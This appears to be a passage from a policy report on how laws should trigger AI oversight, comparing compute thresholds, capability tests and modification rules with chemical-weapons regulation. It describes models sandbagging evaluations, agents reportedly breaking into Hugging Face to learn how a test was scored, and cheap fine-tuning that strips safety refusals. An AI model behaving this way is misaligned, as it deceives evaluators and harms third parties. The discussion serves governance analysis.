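Here α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. If α is 2, a one-unit rise in capability from half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty to half a unit above it raises the score from 27 to 73 per cent. A one-unit rise from two units above the difficulty to three raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so nearly two years of progress would barely change the score on a benchmark that easy.

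METR, which tests AI models, has reached such a ceiling. It measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a result of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A law could still use those tasks to apply a trigger of eight hours, but not one of 40 hours.

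Combining many benchmarks into one score means models take longer to reach the maximum, but it hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index and led in mathematics, but not in software engineering. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks or chemical weapons would need tests of the specific skills involved.

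Unlike a chemical reactor, which holds the same volume whether or not an inspector is watching, a model may also behave differently because it detects a test. It might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators could then learn little from a failed test, even about what the model could do under those exact conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR concluded in an investigation published in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. This was not sandbagging, but an agent that can find out how it is scored could also use that knowledge to get a low score deliberately.

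Developers also test their own models, and they usually choose the tests, when to run them and how much effort to put into elicitation. If a high score would lead to expensive safeguards or a delay, a company has a reason to limit that effort. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise to check the results and that no mature group of independent testers existed. The European AI Office has since gained the power to test models itself, which should help if it has enough skilled staff.

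OpenAI's finding on Astra shows that a company will sometimes report a result that restricts its own product. Outsiders seldom see the doubtful cases, so it is unclear how often companies decide them in their own favour. Compute is easier to verify, because a developer's figure can be checked against a cloud provider's records.

### What a regulator can learn, and when

The usefulness of each measure changes over a model's life.

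| Stage | Training compute | Direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | An estimate from the planned size and data | Only forecasts of capability, which are unreliable |
| During training | A running total that a cloud provider can check | Results for an unfinished model |
| Before release | A final total, with no detail about particular skills | Evidence of some capabilities, but rarely proof that others are absent |
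| After release | The same total, unless someone trains the model further | New results, if someone tests again with better methods |

Of the two measures, only training compute can trigger a duty before training begins. This can give the authority time to arrange tests and the developer time to protect the weights. But no one should rely on a low compute figure for long. If an authority decides in 2026 that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is harmless, that decision depends partly on the prompting methods, tools and inference budgets of that year.

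Once the model exists, testing can give the authority much better information, particularly if outsiders choose the tests and have enough time and money to elicit the model's capabilities. A report that the model failed a test means little unless the authority also knows how many attempts were made, which tools were allowed, how much inference was used and whether the testers fine-tuned the model.

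Heim and Koessler suggest periodically testing improved versions of a model. If a later test finds something dangerous, a developer that still controls the weights can add safeguards or withdraw access, but one that has made them public can only warn people.

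## When does an AI model that needs modification count as capable?

The European and Californian rules now in force count a modification only if it uses a great deal of computing power. President Biden's 2023 order was broader and covered models that someone could "easily" modify, but it never defined "easily". Some of the most worrying modifications, such as removing a model's refusals, use too little computing power to reach a compute-based threshold.

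### What "easily" leaves out

The definition in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. This is the opposite of a modification exemption, because an easily modified model counted even before anyone had modified it.

But the order did not specify who would modify the model, or with how much time and money. A change that takes a specialist team a weekend might take a hobbyist a year, or be impossible without data that only a few laboratories hold. It was also unclear whether connecting a model to a search engine would count as modifying it or just using it.

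Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a company could not claim an exemption by arguing that its safeguards were hard to remove. The word "easily" mattered mainly for a model that lacked a dangerous capability but might acquire it, for instance through further training on chemistry.

The definition excluded small models, however easy they were to modify, because the order also required at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, criticised this condition in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, though only the latter was large enough to qualify. Some biological design tools were also too small, with only hundreds of millions of parameters.

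The order's interim test and the proposed rule in the Federal Register both relied on compute, so nobody had to decide what "easily" meant.

### California's two answers

An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, offered developers a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's requirements. To claim it, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes made after training.

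Under that version, a capability counted even if outside experts would have to fine-tune the model to demonstrate it. Unlike the federal order, it specified whose skill mattered, but it set no budget or deadline for the experts. Since a failed test rarely proves that a model lacks a capability, few developers of powerful open models could have claimed the exemption with confidence.

Later versions of the bill replaced the exemption with compute and cost thresholds. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

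A model with smaller modifications counted as a "derivative", as did an exact copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives, so someone was responsible for every version, however little the modification cost. Developers of open models objected that they would be responsible for changes they could neither see nor prevent.

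SB 53, the law California passed instead, has no rule on derivatives. It counts the computing used for later modifications towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations only when the same developer makes them. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the company. If a second company makes the modification, neither has used enough to be covered, although the resulting weights could be identical.

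### The European one-third rule

The AI Act recognizes that fine-tuning can produce a new model but does not specify how much fine-tuning it takes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines (reprinted in PPC Land, 2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's proxy for a significant difference is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

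If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models.

The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The arithmetic supports this. To reach the threshold, a modifier would need about a third as many training tokens as the original developer used, because compute for a given model rises in proportion to the number of tokens. For the hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 3.3 trillion. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would use about one 33,000th of the compute needed.

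The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. That is a reason to scale the threshold with the number of weights, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. Suppose two models each have 100 billion weights, but one was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. Fine-tuning either model on the same data takes the same compute, yet someone modifying the second may use twice as much compute before becoming a provider.

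The one-third figure is used because the Commission expects that much extra training to change a model significantly. The guidelines cite no experiment that shows where the change becomes significant. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

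Pacchiardi and colleagues described two ways to judge how much a model's behaviour has changed between versions. Testers can compare the two versions directly, or an authority can predict the difference from proxies such as compute and the amount of new data. Direct comparison takes longer but can reveal changes that an overall score hides. For example, two versions might both score 80 per cent on a test while failing different questions. They left the choice of threshold to policymakers and proposed experiments to test how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour.

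### Two modifications of 30 per cent

Suppose a company trains a systemic-risk model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another company modifies it twice, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. Neither modification reaches the threshold of one third of the original compute, which is 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together they use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60 per cent of the original.

The guidelines do not say whether to add them up. The outcome depends on how the modifier reads the rule and what it knows about the original model:

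| Way of applying the rule | Compute compared | Threshold | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step against the original model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Second step against the once-modified model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.73 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Both steps together against the original | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | Yes, at the second step |
| Original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, at the first step |

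The best argument for adding up the compute used in each step is that the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion". The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and dividing the work in two doesn't make the final change smaller. Another argument is that, under the guidelines, providers should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

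On the other hand, the criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. The Commission treats successive stages of work as parts of one model only when the original provider carries them out or has them done on its behalf. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, confirms that the threshold for creating a new model applies only to downstream actors.

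A company that planned both steps from the start would have a weak case for counting them separately. Two unrelated companies that each did one step would have a much stronger case. The Commission says it will assess cases individually, so a modifier cannot be sure in advance how the steps will be counted.

If each step is measured against the latest version, a chain of modifiers could change a model a great deal without any of them becoming a provider. Three steps that each add just under a third of the compute used so far would bring the total to almost (4/3)³, or about 2.37, times the original. Together, the modifiers would have used more compute than the original developer.

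If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, the modifier's threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the true figure. The first step in the example uses more than three times that much. The result is odder here, because a company that takes this step must notify the Commission if it does not know the original figure, but need not if it does.

Even an estimate may not settle the matter, because the Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error. If a modifier estimated the original compute at 3.5 × 10²⁵, the estimate would be within the margin, but the modifier's threshold would fall to 1.17 × 10²⁵ and each step would exceed it.

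For models that are not in the systemic-risk class, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP. If a developer used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but never published the figure, a modifier who cannot estimate it becomes a provider by adding 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Anyone who downloads open weights can count them, but cannot work out the training compute without knowing how much data the developer used.

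### A rule that the Commission dropped

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025) proposed a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for modifying systemic-risk models. Under that draft, each step in the example would have made the modifier a provider. The final rule is looser for every systemic-risk model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The draft also had a rule for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the compute used to train the original model and the compute used to modify it together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier that knew or should have known the original figure would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model. It would then have had to assess the whole model, because nobody had been required to assess the original for systemic risk. The final version's section on modifiers omits this rule.

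Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31 per cent of the original compute. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft would have required the second company to notify the Commission, but under the final criterion that company does not count as a provider.

For a single modification, this gap affects only models trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because adding a third to a smaller total would not take it past 10²⁵. With two modifications, each measured against the original, the range would start at 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission can still designate such a model if it finds one.

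### Removing safeguards

Compute is a good proxy for modification only if making a model much more dangerous takes a lot of compute. Removing refusals is the clearest counterexample. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

The guidelines give a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for one widely used processor, so it could perform at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in half an hour. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is more than a million times the compute that Volkov could have used.

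Companies that keep their weights private may still let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undermined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The company can screen the training data and cancel the customer's account, which the developer of an open model cannot do. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may also help decide whether such a change counts as the customer's or the original provider's.

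Both results come from older models, and developers have since worked on more durable safeguards. The modifications made the models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. They weren't meant to add knowledge, so the increase in danger depends on how much dangerous knowledge the model already had.

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. This assumption is hard to believe if the risk assessment relied on refusals that someone could remove in half an hour, but more plausible if the original developer had already assessed the model as though it would not refuse.

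### Adding knowledge

OpenAI tested the effect of hostile fine-tuning before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was already available.

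This is a practical way to find out what a model "could" do after modification, because the company tried it and measured the result. But the company had an interest in releasing the model, and the finding shows what one team achieved in 2025, while other people can keep trying for years with better data and methods.

The comparison with other open models could also allow a large increase in capability over a long series of releases, since each one can be slightly better than the last. The comparison with a fixed risk level avoids this problem, provided the company doesn't move the level.

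Some developers may be able to make dangerous knowledge harder to add to a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, which took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards added after training.

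These models were small, and the result may not hold for much larger ones. But it shows that two models of the same size can have very different conversion times, even though a rule based on a share of the original compute would treat them alike.

### Adding tools

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. A safeguard that makes one kind of modification take longer may therefore do little against another.

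Connecting a model to tools or letting it reason for longer requires no further training, so the one-third rule, which measures only training compute, counts these changes as zero. If tools alone produced the 5- to 30-fold gains that Pistillo and colleagues reported for improvements after training, the model in the example would perform like one trained with between 2 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but whoever modified it would not have to give notice.

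Someone could reply that adding a tool changes the surrounding system rather than the model. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which consist of a model and the software around it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a system can move into a stricter class when someone puts it to a high-risk use.

For high-risk systems, the Act uses a "substantial modification" test with no compute threshold. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that this test does not work well for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. CERRE sees a similar difficulty with general-purpose and agentic systems, whose purpose is harder to define.

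### Does a safeguard remove a capability?

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers two releases of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

If two releases share an underlying model and one refuses a request that the other would answer, the model has the capability in both cases. The safeguard controls who can use it. Anthropic could convert the guarded release into the less restricted one almost immediately, because it controls the safeguards. An outsider would have to bypass the safeguards, get access to the less restricted release or steal the weights. Whether the guarded release counts as "capable" therefore depends partly on whose access the rule covers.

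A reporting duty should depend on what a model can do without its safeguards, as it did under Biden's order and does under the European rules, because the authority needs to know what the model could do if it were stolen or its filters failed. A rule about who may buy access could reasonably consider the version the customer will use instead, as long as the safeguards work.

Filtering the training data is a harder case, because the model may never have learned the dangerous material. A company contesting the systemic-risk classification can cite its data curation as evidence, so filtering could help its argument where refusal training could not. Filtering would seldom be enough, though, since the test is whether the model matches the most advanced models overall, and a model with excellent programming skills and no knowledge of toxins could still do so.

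### Changes outside the European duties

Even a company whose modification passes the one-third threshold becomes a provider only if it places the model on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for a product or service offered to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A research company that modifies a model only to look for flaws in its own software would probably not meet either condition.

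One of the Act's introductory recitals states that a company's purely internal use of its own model should not normally bring duties, but that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, creates another gap. When a company works out whether the smaller model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines let it leave out the compute used to train the larger model. It must generally count the compute used to generate the answers, including those it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible.

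Developers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk class also have lighter duties. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on the model, provided the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. So the Act requires less documentation of the models that outsiders can most easily change. The Commission justifies this by saying that publishing the weights and information about the model's design already makes the model transparent. That helps people test the original model, but it does not reveal how others have changed their copies.

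### Would every open model count?

The main objection to counting possible modifications is that nearly every open model would count as capable. As with chemical plants, a definition that doesn't limit how much modification is needed would cover harmless cases, such as student projects, as well as potentially dangerous ones.

In 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and that a ban would make it harder for researchers to gather that evidence. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Its case against restrictions is weaker when applied to a duty to report, which is much milder than a ban, but reporting would still burden small developers.

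NTIA also proposed measuring what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open ones. This is a kind of conversion time for the whole field. It matters because a capability may be impossible to withdraw once an open model has it. If the runway is six months and a government needs nine to agree on a response, then to finish in time it has to start at least three months before the capability appears in closed models.

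The European threshold is easier to defend than its low chance of catching modifications suggests. It determines when the modifier must report. The original developer of a systemic-risk model has already notified the Commission and must keep assessing the model. A criminal who removes safeguards would not file a notice under any threshold, so the original developer's assessment is more informative.

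This defence depends on whether the original developer can foresee what others will do with the model. The Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

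A developer can still test specific modifications, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer might report that a skilled team with $1 million and three months could not make a model reach a stated level of danger. "Could be modified" would then mean modified with that much money and time, and a student project that poses no danger after that much effort would not count as capable. For an open model, the developer would have to run the test before release.

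## How could the two kinds of trigger be combined, and at what cost?

Most proposals that combine the two kinds of trigger use them in sequence. Owners first come to the authority's attention through an activity they can easily measure, and a judgement about capability then determines their other obligations. The paperwork would cost little at the thresholds governments have proposed so far, but expert judgement would be harder to supply. Each design also still misses some dangerous plants or models.

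### A short notice, then a finding

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 used a single threshold to trigger both the short notice and the detailed questions that followed. A combined design would lower the threshold for the notice, perhaps to 10²⁴ operations, and impose heavier duties only after tests suggested that a model was dangerous. Heim and Koessler similarly proposed using training compute as a first filter.

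The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, has a similar structure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have some duties, and richer developers would have more. The top tier would cover developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

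Developers in the top tier would have to hire a government-licensed verifier and open their records to it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict its development or use.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if duties depend on dangerous capabilities, developers will have a reason not to look for them. One answer is to require testing once a developer passes the compute threshold, and to have outsiders check the testing. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest towards this in its top tier. Developers in the middle tier would need an annual outside audit, but the auditor would check whether they had followed their own safety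 plan, not whether the plan was good enough.

Two Senate bills emphasise different kinds of trigger. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines the models it covers by capability. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would give the government compulsory access to those models, but developers would not need approval to release them or have to fix the problems testers found. Warner's approach avoids the weaknesses of compute as a proxy, but someone has to judge a model's capability before anyone knows whether the bill covers it.

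The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill would override similar state laws. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with such laws in August, and the bill's supporters name them as California, New York and Illinois.

### A presumption the owner can rebut

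In the European Union, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. A similar rule for chemicals might treat any site making more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year as quickly convertible, unless the owner showed that the equipment was dedicated to a single product. An inspector could confirm this in one visit, and the finding would hold until someone changed the equipment.

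Evidence about a model is weaker because a better prompting method can overturn a test result a month later. The European rules at least still apply to a doubtful case while the Commission decides.

A presumption can only remove cases, though, so it does not cover a small versatile plant or an unusually efficient model that falls below the threshold. An authority that uses a presumption also needs the power to add cases, which the Commission has.

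### A register with random checks

West Germany's 1988 plan would have listed capable chemical plants and sent inspectors to a random selection of them. For AI, computing sites are the natural things to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) need.

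If inspectors made 100 random visits a year, they would visit each of those sites once every three to 13 years on average. The average interval for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) is about 33 years. Lowering the limit to 0.1 megawatts would bring in 10,000 to 30,000 sites and lengthen the average interval to between 100 and 300 years.

A government could leave secret sites off this register too, but outsiders are more likely to notice a large data centre than a hidden chemical plant. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

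But a visit to a data centre reveals less than a visit to a chemical plant. An inspector at a plant can take a sample and test it for undeclared chemicals. At a data centre, the inspector can count chips and measure power, but cannot tell from a few hours on site what a customer's model can do or whether someone has copied its weights.

### Reporting what developers discover

A duty to report can also begin when someone discovers a dangerous capability, whatever the model's size. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version loosely based on how security researchers privately report software flaws. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would send evidence to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies that could act before the public learned of the capability.

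In one of their scenarios, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. In another, an improvement makes an open-source biological design tool much better at designing pathogens. The second scenario supports their scheme better, because some biological design tools are far too small to reach a compute threshold.

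Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers expect this vagueness to make some companies report too much to avoid liability, and others report too little because they fear that legal protections would not cover a particular report. They recommend that government and industry agree on common terms for reporting and ranking capabilities. That should reduce the confusion, but a developer that never tests its model would still have nothing to report.

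Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a version that partly closes this gap. Large developers would state at regular intervals whether they had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and which tests they had used. A company that had run no tests would have to say so. Between these statements, developers would also disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, so nobody would have to decide whether a change created a "new" model.

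The Chemical Weapons Convention places no comparable duty on ordinary industry. An engineer who realises that a dye plant could make a Schedule 2 chemical has nothing to declare until someone plans to make the chemical.

### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main proposal is to regulate companies rather than models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that many risks come from how a company behaves, such as guarding a valuable algorithm badly or failing to vet its staff. A company might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own and another that knows a lot about pathogens, and the combination could be more dangerous than either.

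They also think spending is easier to define than training compute. Regulators writing a compute rule have to decide whether to count the lost work twice if a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data. States could decide differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

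A company could try to evade a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act and a draft statute by Ball both count affiliates together, though Ball's draft measures size by users instead, with a threshold of 25 million average monthly users in the United States.

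The choice of measure matters for new companies. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue would not face California's heaviest duties, however much it had raised from investors. It would reach the FRONTIER Act's middle tier once it had spent $1 billion on AI, because its revenue would already exceed the $50 million that tier also requires.

Small developers are a harder problem. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a spending trigger would miss most of the people who had such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they do not have a very good answer, although they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient. A similar trigger for chemicals would cover the largest manufacturers but miss a small contractor with one versatile production line.

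### One plant and one model

Suppose a contractor's multipurpose plant makes 120 tonnes of drug ingredients in 2027 and stands idle in 2028. None of its products is on a schedule or contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so the plant falls below the current thresholds. Its staff could convert it in three weeks to make a chemical weapon.

Suppose also that a company releases an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second company then fine-tunes it for hacking with 3 × 10²² FLOP, or half a per cent of the original compute. The fine-tuning takes about two weeks on 64 rented H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

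The first design requires a notice from anyone who makes more than 50 tonnes of organic chemicals a year or plans to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Heavier duties follow if experts find that a skilled team with $1 million could reach a dangerous capability within three months. The second design is a register of plants that their owners could convert within three months and of computing sites with at least 10,000 H100s. Inspectors visit a random tenth of the registered facilities each year.

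| Event | Notice and finding | Register and random checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant makes 120 tonnes in 2027 | The owner sends a notice by March 2028, and heavier duties follow the experts' finding | The plant is on the register if its owner judges it honestly, with a one-in-ten chance of a visit |
| The plant stands idle in 2028 | The owner owes no new notice | The plant stays on the register |
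| The first company trains the model on 10,000 H100s in about 18 days | It sends a notice beforehand, and experts can try hostile fine-tuning before release | The chance of a visit during training is about 1 in 200 |
| The second company fine-tunes the model | It owes no notice | A visitor would see one small customer among many |

The register is better for keeping track of the idle plant, and the notice is better for identifying the model in time. Neither design detects what the second company does as it happens. The first design can only account for it in advance, and only if the experts think of trying the same thing.

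### Repairing the exemptions

A rule could replace "significant" or "easily" with a specific conversion time, equal to the interval between inspections plus the time governments need to respond. With yearly inspections and a three-month response, owners would have to declare any plant they could convert within 15 months.

This reasoning does not hold for open-weight models, because nobody inspects the copies after release. A figure of three months and $1 million would instead describe how much effort the model can withstand, and would need updating as fine-tuning became cheaper.

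Any such figure depends on an estimate, so the rule needs a margin of safety. If conversions sometimes take a quarter less time than engineers predict, a 15-month rule should cover every plant with an estimate of up to 20 months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a compute threshold be lowered when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. They also want a substantial margin, because they consider present tests too imprecise to set the new figure exactly.

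Requiring notice before a material change would let the authority examine the change before it happens. The FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring this. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, and its examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature. This definition could cover new tools, which the European one-third rule counts as zero. But the developer may publish its report on the day of deployment, and the definition still depends on what counts as "significant". The bill leaves the detailed criteria to a Commerce Department official.

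The authority should measure each change from a fixed baseline rather than from the latest version, so that successive changes add up. At a plant, the baseline could be a short description of the equipment at the first declaration. A model could carry a running total of the compute used to modify it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that people can strip or forge the records of a model's origin, so a dishonest modifier could delete the total too.

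An exemption could also expire after, say, two years unless the owner showed that it still applied. Existing and proposed expiry rules mostly loosen control instead. Special access to converted weapons factories lasts ten years before the Executive Council reconsiders it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days, although the Secretary can renew a final order after a new finding. The bill also requires a review of its thresholds every two years. The official in charge could only raise them, but would have to consider algorithmic efficiency, which is usually a reason to lower them.

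| Repair | Nearest precedent | Only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conversion time | None with a figure; a converted weapons factory must be no easier to turn back than other civilian facilities | A limit in months, with a budget for models |
| Notice before a material change | 180 days for Schedule 1 facilities | Reports on substantially modified models, in the FRONTIER Act |
| Adding up successive changes | EU and Californian rules, for one developer's own training | A total that follows a model from one modifier to the next |
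| Margin of safety | Schedule 2 declarations start at a tenth of the inspection threshold | A margin for errors in capability tests |
| Expiry with review | Ten years of special access to converted weapons factories | An exemption that lapses unless the owner renews it |

### Triggers in proposed AI treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give compute thresholds. The four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. All four ban the largest training runs. Three also limit computing power, which makes possession of chips a trigger. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so their limits on operations per second are easy to convert into numbers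 of chips.

| Proposal | Training runs | Computing power | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitored above 10²² | Monitored above 16 H100s | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | Banned above 10²⁷ FLOP; licensed above 10²⁵ | Banned above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second; licensed above 10¹⁷ | 10,000; 100 |
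| *Keep the Future Human* | Banned above 10²⁷ FLOP; licensed above 10²⁵ | Banned above 10²⁰ FLOP a second; licensed above 10¹⁸ | 100,000; 1,000 |

Capability plays a small part in these plans. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, and sets no compute threshold for them. Al Ramiah and colleagues use capability tests to reset the compute threshold, but reject them as the main trigger because no test covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

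If the trigger were based on chips, an inspector could count them, check them against a registry of chip locations and measure the site's power use. If it were based on training runs, the inspector could rerun part of a declared run and compare the results, or use cryptographic methods meant to prove what a computer ran without revealing the developer's secrets. For a capability trigger, the inspector would need access to the model and enough time to test it. The tests could confirm that the model had a capability but could seldom rule one out.

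Each kind of check works only at sites the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most undisguised sites with 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Two of the licensing limits in the table would therefore apply to sites that outsiders could hardly find. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The satellite estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may find more.

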